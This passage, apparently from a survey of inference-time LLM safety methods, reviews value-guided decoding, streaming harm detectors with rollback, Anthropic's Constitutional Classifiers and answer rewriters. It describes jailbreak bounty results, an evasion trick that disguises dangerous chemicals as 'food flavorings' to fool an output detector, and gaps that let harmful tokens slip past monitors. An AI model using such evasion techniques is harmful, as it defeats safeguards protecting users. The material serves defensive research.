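For a mixture of prompts, the mean in the formula equals the overall share of harmful answers divided by the overall share of safe ones, because a prompt with a low p contributes few safe generations. If 84% of a model's answers are safe, the limit for c = 0.2 is 0.25 × 0.16/0.84, or 4.8%. The limit can be much higher for a single hard prompt. It is 25% at p = 0.5 and 100% at p = 0.2, where it no longer has any effect.

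### Calibration for estimated values

The proof fails for a learned value function because the estimated odds need not stay the same on average from one token to the next. A network might, for instance, underestimate the value of every answer about medicine. Random errors matter too, because a single estimate below c triggers an intervention, and a 500-token answer has 500 chances for such an error.

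Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by choosing c from data. They collect answers the base model wrote without steering, keep only the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value each one reached. The method would have intervened in exactly those answers whose lowest value is below c. They then choose the highest c that keeps the number of such answers within a limit based on α, the rate of needless interventions they accept. With 860 safe answers and α at 5%, the limit is 42 answers.

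The guarantee holds for any network, even an inaccurate one, but only if new prompts and answers come from the same mixture as the calibration data. Calibrating on ordinary questions would therefore guarantee nothing about jailbreaks. The rate is also an average, so interventions could be rare overall but common on one topic. And the guarantee doesn't limit the number of harmful answers, since a useless network could meet it with a c so low that the filter hardly ever intervened.

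### How well the filter worked

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three collections of prompts. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge labelled harmless.

| Prompts | Base model | Value-filtered decoding | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 |

The filter reduced the share of harmful answers by about half to nearly three quarters. The figures for the two steering methods have standard errors of about two to three percentage points, so the filter's lead over controlled decoding is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF.

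The comparison is also somewhat misleading because controlled decoding ran with λ at 0.2, the weakest of the study's five settings. The researchers chose this setting so that the two methods would aim for a similar value. At that setting, a token with a value of 1 gains only 22% over a token with a value of 0. In tests across the full range of settings, the filter kept answers much closer to the base model's. But at the same level of safety, it was usually only about as helpful as the other methods, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it had no advantage in helpfulness.

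The gains in harmlessness also required many needless interventions. The results in the table used a permitted rate of needless interventions of 45% for HH-RLHF, 85% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 65% for BeaverTails. The next table gives results for other rates.

| Permitted needless interventions (α) | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: answers left unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: answers left unchanged |
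|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.830 | 83% | 0.865 | 85% |
| 25% | 0.895 | 64% | 0.855 | 69% |
| 45% | 0.935 | 44% | 0.900 | 48% |
| 65% | 0.960 | 31% | 0.925 | 31% |
| 85% | 0.960 | 13% | 0.950 | 15% |

With α at 5%, the filter left most answers unchanged, but the results were no safer than the base model's. Answers became clearly safer only when the filter was allowed to intervene needlessly in at least a quarter of safe answers on HH-RLHF and about half on BeaverTails. Even then, it intervened in fewer answers than the other steering methods, which changed every one. A more accurate network would allow a higher threshold for the same α.

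Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the answers used to train the network and judged the results. If it consistently missed some kind of harm, the network would have learned to miss it too, and the test would not have counted it. Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge's labels with their own on 280 answers and found 91% agreement. The 9% disagreement is larger than the share of answers that were still harmful after filtering. All the steering methods in the study used the same network, so this problem affects the measured gain over the base model more than the differences between the methods.

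Some answers got worse with the filter. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, Mistral without steering refused and suggested safer topics. The filtered answer began with the same refusal but then described what the device contains. A filter with exact values would have excluded that ending.

### How errors in the values affect the choice

An error in the estimated values affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the toast example with c at 0.2, errors of up to 0.1 would change nothing, because no word has a value between 0.1 and 0.3. With c at 0.55, an error of that size could push "old" below the threshold and shift 44% of the probability to "busy".

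Under controlled decoding, any error in the values can change the token probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no value is off by more than η, the errors move at most a fraction tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens. For η = 0.1, this limit is 1% when λ is 0.2 and 46% when λ is 10. Controlled decoding is therefore more sensitive to errors the harder it steers, while the filter is sensitive when many likely tokens have values near c.

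The researchers also added random noise to the estimates. When the noise was twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, harmlessness under the filter was 0.945 on HH-RLHF, 0.875 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.895 on BeaverTails. The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But random noise is a mild test, because a real network's errors are more likely to be the same at every step of a certain kind of answer.

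### InferenceGuard's "almost sure" safety

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee about safety itself in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model scores the answer as it grows, and InferenceGuard subtracts each score from the budget. If the budget runs out, the answer gets an infinite penalty. The method looks for the strategy with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty also reflects how well the answer does its task.

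The proof is that a strategy with any chance of exhausting the budget would have an infinite average penalty. A strategy with a finite average penalty therefore stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely" in mathematical terms.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The cost function must work on unfinished answers, be bounded and never be negative. With negative costs, an answer could exhaust the budget in the middle and recover by the end. Cost models trained on comparisons can produce negative scores, so a system would have to set these to zero. The proof also assumes that the best strategy has a finite average penalty, which is the same as assuming that some strategy never exceeds the budget.

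In practice, the program only approximates the best strategy. It samples many continuations of 32 tokens, uses a trained network to predict which will stay within the budget, and keeps the most promising quarter. It also uses a large finite penalty instead of the infinite one. If every continuation fails, the program samples once more, avoiding the tokens it has already tried, and then proceeds with the continuations it has.

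With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, 100% did. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the network, guide the search and evaluate the results, so a harmful answer would count as safe if the cost model scored it as harmless. This cost model comes from the Safe RLHF project, as does the error-prone one that Pandit and colleagues tested.

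A cumulative budget can also favour short answers, since each extra token may add to the safety cost. Ji and colleagues found that ARGS, which they adapted to include this cost, often stayed within the budget by writing very short answers of little use. They left jailbreaks to future work, so neither the guarantee nor the results cover these prompts, where a guarantee is most needed.

### When the value network learns nothing useful

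Value networks can also fail on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues applied controlled decoding and ARGS to two base models of similar size. They measured the average reward model score, which reflects general quality as well as safety. Each base model had its own reward model, so scores are comparable only within a row. SHP is a collection of questions from Reddit.

| Base model and prompts | No steering | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
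|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | no gain | 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | no gain | 2.97 |

Controlled decoding helped Qwen but not Llama. On HH-RLHF, Llama's score fell as λ rose, even when λ was small. When the researchers retrained the value network with a different reward model, the best setting improved the score by only 0.06, which they could not distinguish from noise. Doubling the training data, changing the learning rate and changing the network design didn't help either. They conclude that the network's predictions gave no meaningful estimate of how Llama's answers would turn out. They suggest this may be because Llama's answers to the test prompts differed too much from its answers to the training prompts.

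Mudgal and colleagues found that a value network trained for one base model could also improve another without further training. But the Llama result shows that a network may fail even on the base model it was trained for, so this transfer can't be assumed. Anyone using the method would have to test it on their own model first.

ARGS worked on Llama, although it scores every fragment as if it were a finished answer. The reward model evidently contained useful information that the value network failed to learn. Another likely reason is that the candidates at each step differ by only one token, so the error from scoring a fragment as finished is probably similar for all of them and has little effect on which one ranks highest.

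But ARGS can produce worse answers when it follows the reward model too closely. Wang and colleagues increased its strength on Qwen3-8B from 0.5 to 2.0 and had GPT-4 compare the answers with unsteered ones. The reward score rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. This is the same overoptimisation that affects best-of-N with too many candidates. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented it but also lowered the reward score.

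Their own remedy is to reshape the rewards before using them. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a limit B, the best choice is to give B to every answer above a certain quality and 0 to every answer below it. In practice they use a smooth curve instead of a sharp step. Training Qwen's value network on the reshaped rewards raised Qwen's scores under controlled decoding from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. They left Llama out of this test because its value network had already failed with the original rewards.

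## Can a system stop or go back in the middle of an answer?

Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to stop the user from reading harmful text. The service could hide the answer until the check is done, but then the user would have to wait for the whole answer. Checking earlier means judging a fragment that could still turn out harmful or harmless.

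A streaming detector checks text as it appears, so it can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part.

### Scoring every token

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight detector with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the answer so far. After each new token, it estimates the probability that the text has become harmful. The program stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that become harmful more gradually. If a single score of 0.70 were enough, an isolated spike would also stop the answer.

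The speed test used one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Scoring one token took 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers at once. Dividing 23.7 by 64 gives 0.37 milliseconds of chip time per token, but each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score. The detector scores one token while the base model writes the next, so it doesn't slow the answer down if the base model writes fewer than about 42 tokens a second. A faster model would have to wait for the detector or let unchecked tokens through.

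### A detector that ignored the answer

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on 478,532 answers, 144,721 of them harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers contained any harmless text before the harm began. A detector can do well on such data by recognising dangerous prompts and using the answers very little.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair had one prompt and two answers, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. The detector flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. In the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm started.

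The detector never flagged only the harmless answer in a pair, which the paper also treats as a sign of the shortcut. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true of a perfect detector. The identical verdicts on 86% of pairs and the early flags are much stronger evidence.

To correct the problem, the researchers generated 106,043 counterfactual answers, about half of them harmful. Each harmless answer had a harmful counterpart with the same prompt and a similar length and vocabulary. About half of the harmful answers began with a harmless passage, such as a caveat or a refusal. The researchers generated the harmless and harmful parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harm started and could label every token.

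Two earlier attempts show why the pairing matters. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful answers, false rejections halved, but the share of harmful answers the detector caught fell by 17 percentage points. In another attempt, the safe and harmful answers in each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but the score on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, probably because the detector had learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

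For the final version, they trained a copy of the detector on the new answers and averaged its weights with the original's. On six benchmarks with 12,347 answers in total, the results were:

| Measure | Original detector | Corrected detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| Average F1 score | 72.8 | 83.6 |

F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. The improvement is probably somewhat smaller on unfamiliar data, because the researchers designed the new answers partly around the original detector's mistakes on these benchmarks. They kept the test answers out of the training data.

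Averaging the weights also made the detector worse at catching answers that turn harmful partway. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged detector scored 47.6% on a measure of this, while the corrected copy alone scored 72.6%. The averaged detector had the higher F1, 81.0 against 76.3. The corrected copy's scores fell in a narrower range, so no single threshold separated harmful answers from harmless ones as well as before, and averaging restored the range. The corrected copy might still be the better choice for a live stream, despite its lower F1.

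### CARE: going back and trying again

Ending the stream leaves the user with half an answer, which is a poor result if the flag was a mistake. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, delete only the latest part and have the base model continue from there. The system works as follows:

1. The base model writes, and the program keeps the latest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer. Older tokens go to the user.
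2. After every 20 new tokens, a detector reads the user's request and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
3. If the detector flags the text, the program deletes the buffer and returns the base model's internal state to the point before it. This is the rollback.
4. The program shows the base model its own deleted text and asks for a brief self-criticism, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
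5. The self-criticism goes into the empty buffer, and the base model fills any remaining space.
6. The detector checks the new text. The program makes up to five attempts and then carries on with the answer even if they all failed.

If the model wrote "too senile to find the office" in the retirement toast, the program could delete the insult and keep the anecdotes the user had already seen. But the model's self-criticism is part of the new text, so the toast would continue with an apology. Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user, but although the user wouldn't see the deleted text, the change in tone would be visible.

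They tested the system with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a collection of risky prompts that Einbinder and colleagues also used. Without intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. The table compares four ways of refilling the buffer after a rollback. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows how many tokens a user waits for, both at the start and after each rollback.

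| What follows the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| The apologetic opening only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism without the set opening | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Self-criticism with the set opening | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Rollback without guidance removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers, even with up to five attempts, probably because the prompt and the earlier part of the answer remain. If the user has already seen "Sure, here are the steps", most continuations will be steps. Resampling has the same difficulty with a jailbreak, but it can at least replace the opening. Self-criticism removed nearly two thirds of the harmful answers but lowered quality by 2.4 points compared with unguided rollback. Either half of the method alone produced most of the reduction in harmful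 answers, so a fixed apology can substitute for asking the model to reflect and takes less compute.

The same HarmBench classifier checked the answers during generation and graded them afterwards, so a harmful answer it missed would have passed both checks. The 4.53% therefore consists of answers that the classifier flagged as harmful but the system failed to repair. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing after the fifth failed attempt, which would remove some of them.

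Rollback can also limit where guided decoding takes effect. When the researchers applied a strong form of contrastive decoding to every token, 6.55% of answers were harmful and the quality score fell to 0.01. When they used it only to refill the buffer after the detector flagged a problem, 4.57% of answers were harmful and the quality score was 49.63. Most answers never triggered the detector, so they kept the base model's wording.

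A variant that uses less compute rolls back once, applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer and stops checking. At the same strength, 3.54% of its answers were harmful, its quality score was 45.41, and the average wait fell from about 58 tokens to 40.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system ends the stream and doesn't try again. It is meant for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a refusal is usually the right outcome. To build the system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example prompts and answers for each kind, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained two detectors on these examples, one for the user's input and one for the model's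 output.

At every token, the output detector scores how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the program stops the stream if the score passes a threshold. Later in training, the researchers replaced each score with the highest score so far, because a stopped stream can't restart when the next token looks harmless. The score is a forecast, like the value function's output, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a streaming detector on similar forecasts.

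They invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

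One attack appeared to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the detector had flagged the answer. A streaming defence depends as much on the code that stops the output as on the detector.

An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and added 23.7% to the computation. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. With rules covering the prototype's wider range of weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The long hours of testing are evidence only about the prototype, because people had not attacked the usable version directly.

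Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the streams stopped soon enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The researchers cut each answer flagged by the output detector at the point where the stream would have ended, and a language model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful. These late stops were 1.17% of attempts, and the system never blocked another 3.3%. A test on complete answers would therefore have missed about a quarter of the failures, or more if some of the unblocked answers were harmless.

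### The successor

An attacker could exploit the separation between the two detectors by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output detector didn't process the prompt, so the answer would appear to be about flavourings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which processes the answer together with the prompt. This made the system harder to break but increased the computation needed for detection by half.

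They reduced the computation needed by using two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the base model already computes while writing. It runs on every token and adds almost no computation. If its score is high, the program calls a second detector, a trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they trigger another check rather than a refusal.

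Ambiguous openings were also a problem in training the probe. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one turns harmful later. If every token has the label of its whole answer, the probe learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a flag.

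The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Cost of detectors, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
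| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 and refuses 87% less often than the first generation (0.05%, compared with the 0.38% from 2025). The reduction is only about a third against the rebuilt older system in the paper's table, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

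The final system saves a great deal of computation, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts, finding one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found 1.75 on average, so finding only one doesn't show that the final system is safer than that classifier. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

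### How long should the buffer be?

Anyone who streams answers has to decide how many tokens to hold back. Holding back b tokens delays the first word by the time it takes to write them, after which the text appears at the usual speed. If the detector flags the answer once the base model has written d harmful tokens, the user has seen d − b of them, or none if b is at least d.

Suppose the base model writes 50 tokens a second and the detector completely misses 20% of harmful answers, roughly HaloGuard's rate on its benchmarks. In the rest, the detector has a 5% chance of firing at each harmful token, so it fires after 20 harmful tokens on average. The chance that it has not fired after b harmful tokens in those answers is 0.95ᵇ.

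| Buffer, tokens | Delay at the start | Detected answers that show some harm first | Average harmful tokens shown in detected answers | All harmful answers that show some harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 36% | 7.2 | 49% |
| 40 | 0.8 s | 13% | 2.6 | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2 s | 5% | 0.9 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0 s | 0.6% | 0.1 | 20% |

Most of the reduction in harmful output comes from the first 40 tokens of buffer. Beyond about 60 tokens, a longer buffer mainly adds delay, because most of the remaining harm is in answers that the detector never flags.

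Checking less often uses up part of the buffer. CARE checks every 20 tokens, so the model may generate up to 19 more tokens after harm becomes recognisable and before the next check. With a 40-token buffer, the detector must recognise the harm from the first 21 harmful tokens to ensure that the user sees none of it.

Some detectors would need a longer buffer than the table suggests. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that, after reading 18% of an answer on average, a detector trained on token-level labels performed at least 95% as well as detectors that read complete answers. Answers in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled averaged about 607 tokens, and 18% of that is about 109 tokens, or 2.2 seconds at the speed assumed here.

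In a system with rollback, a longer buffer also lets the program go back further, possibly to before the answer started to become harmful. Hu and colleagues found that with a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped helping when about 4.5% of answers were still harmful. Longer buffers with only one retry reduced this to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Since the longest buffer they tested was 60 tokens, that wait implies about one rollback per answer. Only 12% of answers had been harmful to begin with, so many of the rollbacks were probably false alarms. Quality also declined as the wait grew.

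The right buffer length also depends on the kind of harm. The first 20 tokens of a long weapons procedure are of little use, so ending the stream slightly late may be acceptable. An insult or a sentence encouraging self-harm can be complete in five tokens, and stopping after the user has read it achieves very little. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe categories, but brief harmful remarks need one at least as much.

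## How can a finished answer be rewritten?

Rewriting, the third way of dealing with a harmful answer, comes from research on rude comments on social media. People wrote those comments, so a program couldn't just generate another one. Some early rewriters replaced single words, later ones rephrased sentences, and recent ones correct whole answers from a language model. A line from the retirement toast, "Martin is too senile to find the office", shows how they differ.

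### Masking words and filling the gaps

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) introduced two methods, CondBERT and ParaGeDi. CondBERT uses a simple classifier to give every word a toxicity weight, then blanks out the words with high weights. BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, fills each gap with one or more harmless words. In the toast, it might replace "senile" with "busy". ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence and steers the wording away from toxic language much as GeDi does.

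CondBERT gives a word the same weight in every sentence, so it can miss an insult made of ordinary words, such as "Just talk like a white person". MaRCo, described by Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, changes that to "Just talk like a good person". It borrows the expert and anti-expert from DExperts. Both are copies of BART, a model that restores damaged text. The expert learned from a million non-toxic comments and the anti-expert from 100,000 toxic ones. The program works as follows:

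1. It hides one word, and both models predict what belongs there.
2. It measures their disagreement as ½[D(P⁺‖P⁻) + D(P⁻‖P⁺)], the average of the KL divergences in the two directions.
3. It does the same for every other word and divides each result by the sentence's mean.
4. It masks all the words that score above a threshold.
5. An ordinary BART model writes the sentence again, while the expert and anti-expert adjust its word probabilities.

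Suppose only "senile", "busy" and "tired" could fill the gap where "senile" appears. The expert gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The two models' disagreement is then 0.69. If it is 0.02 for each of the other seven words in the text, the disagreement at "senile" is nearly seven times the mean for all eight, so the program masks it.

In the last step, ordinary BART receives the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the expert and anti-expert receive only the masked version. The new logits are z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻, as in DExperts but with separate strengths for the expert and the anti-expert. If ordinary BART makes "senile" 55 times as likely as "busy" and both strengths are 2, the combination can make "busy" about 6 times as likely as "senile". Where the expert and anti-expert nearly agree, the output follows the original sentence,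 so a word that the program masked by mistake can come back.

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on microaggressions (subtly insulting remarks) and on hate speech that people wrote to evade a detector. The table gives average toxicity as measured by Perspective API.

| Test sentences | Unedited | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions from a blog | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
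| Microaggressions from Reddit | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| Hate speech | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo's rewrites get toxicity scores from Perspective that are at most 6% lower than CondBERT's, but human raters saw a bigger difference. They judged MaRCo's version the less toxic one 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. The human ratings are better evidence here because Perspective gives subtle insults low scores. The unedited blog remarks averaged only 0.272, so a system that used Perspective to decide what to rewrite would probably have left most of them unchanged.

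Another way to choose which words to replace is to find those that contribute most to a detector's decision. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) measure each word's contribution, then replace the most important words until the decision changes. In one example, the program turned a swear word into "hell" but also changed "you" to "they". A final pass measures which replacements mattered and tries again, to keep more of the original text. This kind of search is prone to safety hacking because it looks for the smallest edit that changes the detector's decision.

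### Learning from pairs of sentences

Rewriting can also be treated as translation from toxic into neutral English, but a model then needs pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to learn from. To create these pairs, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, paid crowdworkers to rewrite toxic sentences. They took 21,000 sentences of 5 to 20 tokens from three collections of online comments and gave each to three workers. Other workers then checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still offensive, and the writers were paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. Writers could also answer that a sentence was impossible to rewrite, for instance because its content was as insulting as its wording.

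Workers produced at least one approved rewrite for 12,610 sentences, at a total cost of about $800. They made only 1.36 edits per sentence on average. Logacheva and colleagues trained BART on most of these pairs and compared it with older methods on 200 test sentences, with researchers rating the results by hand. The table also shows what each method did with one real comment, "your types of examples are idiotic".

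| Method | Rewritten comment | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | your types of examples are. | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | your types of examples are very interesting. | 93.5% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | Your types of examples are weird. | 93.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | Your types of examples are not good. | 83.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 76% |

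The methods were much closer in automatic scoring, with combined scores of 0.62 for both CondBERT and ParaGeDi and 0.68 for BART. The human ratings clearly show that training on pairs helped. But BART left 17% of the sentences toxic, compared with 6.5% for CondBERT, so a safety system would have to check BART's rewrites.

The test was also fairly easy for BART, because crowdworkers had managed to rewrite every test sentence and BART had learned from rewrites collected in the same way. A version trained on 1,393 pairs from an existing paraphrase collection met all three criteria only 50% of the time.

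### Aligner: a separate model that corrects whole answers

Like a detector, a rewriter for whole answers needs to see the user's question as well as the answer. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a small language model that reads both and writes a corrected answer. It was trained on about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a correction. Older chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators corrected them to follow written principles, leaving unchanged any that already did.

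Correcting an answer may be easier than writing one because most of it can be copied. To fix the toast, Aligner can keep the anecdotes about Martin and only has to detect the insult and rewrite the end of one line. Ji and colleagues therefore trained Aligner first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. The copying stage improved the final results.

They also explain why the corrector can be trained without access to the base model's weights. Let π(y|x) be the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and μ(c|y,x) the corrector's probability of turning y into c. Together they produce c with probability

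Σ μ(c|y,x)·π(y|x),

added up over all possible first answers y. This sum is at least as large as its single term for the original answer o in the training data. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log(probability of c) ≤ −log μ(c|o,x) − log π(o|x).

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so training the corrector on its own lowers an upper limit on the whole system's error. The limit is very loose for long answers, because the probability of any one long answer is tiny. The argument supports the training method but doesn't show how well it will work.

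In tests on 11 base models with two collections of risky questions, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved harmlessness by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9% on average. These percentages summarise comparisons between corrected and original answers, not the fall in the number of harmful answers. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, which matches the average for two ordinary dialogue tests of empathy and reasoning.

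How much Aligner improved harmlessness depended heavily on the base model. The gain was 58.9% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but only 3.3% for Llama 2 70B, which had extensive safety training. GPT-4 gained 26.9% in harmlessness and 17.5% in helpfulness. Some of its refusals had been so brief that they scored poorly on both, and Aligner improved them by adding information.

The results support the idea that correction is relatively easy. An Aligner with 2 billion parameters improved harmlessness by about 22% on average, and one with 13 billion improved it by 26%. On GPT-4's answers, the smallest Aligner improved harmlessness the most, by 28.9%. However, GPT-4 wrote some of the training corrections, so the small model may partly have learned to apply GPT-4's standards to GPT-4's answers.

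Aligner can edit an answer to varying degrees. When Ji and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to its internal values, it corrected more heavily, and when they subtracted it, Aligner copied more. The amount of editing changed almost in proportion to the multiple. An operator could in principle use this to control how heavily Aligner edits, though the experiment didn't measure how different settings affect safety.

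### Asking a general model to keep or rewrite

A general chat model can rewrite text without special training. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo instructions and a few examples, and its best version beat the trained models of the time on ParaDetox. General models have also replaced crowdworkers in creating training data. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini for the whole annotation process, which produced 8,276 pairs of hateful and rewritten sentences, and then trained a larger version of BART on them.

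A base model can also revise its own answers. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two ways of doing this. In one, the model followed revision prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for having a model revise its answers according to written principles. In the other, the model criticised its answer before improving it. The table shows the gains in harmlessness.

| Base model | Revision prompts | Self-criticism | Aligner-7B |
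|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Alpaca 7B | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner does better than revision prompts and self-criticism on both harmlessness and helpfulness. However, revision prompts made Llama 2 13B safer than Aligner did, and both prompting methods improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did. Self-criticism made Beaver's answers more harmful, so it isn't safe to assume that a weak model can repair its own mistakes.

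A newer type of prompt combines detection with rewriting. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewriter the user's message, the answer and a definition of one kind of harm. If the answer is harmful by that definition, the rewriter must return only a corrected version. If not, it returns an empty string, and the program can release the original. A harmless answer would therefore reach the user without the accidental changes that a rewriter might make while copying it.

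### A detector and six correctors in one model

Campbell and colleagues, most of them at IBM, used this prompt in a modular system they published in September 2026. The system has a router and six correctors, one for each category of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category. The router, which is the detector, reads a finished answer and either selects one of the six categories or finds no harm.

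The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. An ordinary adapter affects every token, so the model would have to process the whole conversation again each time the program switched to a different adapter. These adapters take effect only after a special activation sequence. For the toast, the system would do the following:

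1. The base model writes the toast.
2. The program adds the router's activation sequence, and the router classifies the toast, probably as social bias.
3. The program replaces that sequence with the one for the social bias corrector.
4. The corrector writes a new toast, using the calculations that the base model has already stored.

A company can add a corrector for a new kind of harm by training an adapter for it and retraining the router. Unlike Aligner, the adapters need access to the base model's weights, so most customers of closed models couldn't use them. The system also corrects only one kind of harm per answer. If the toast contained both a slur and a threat, the router would select a corrector for only one of them.

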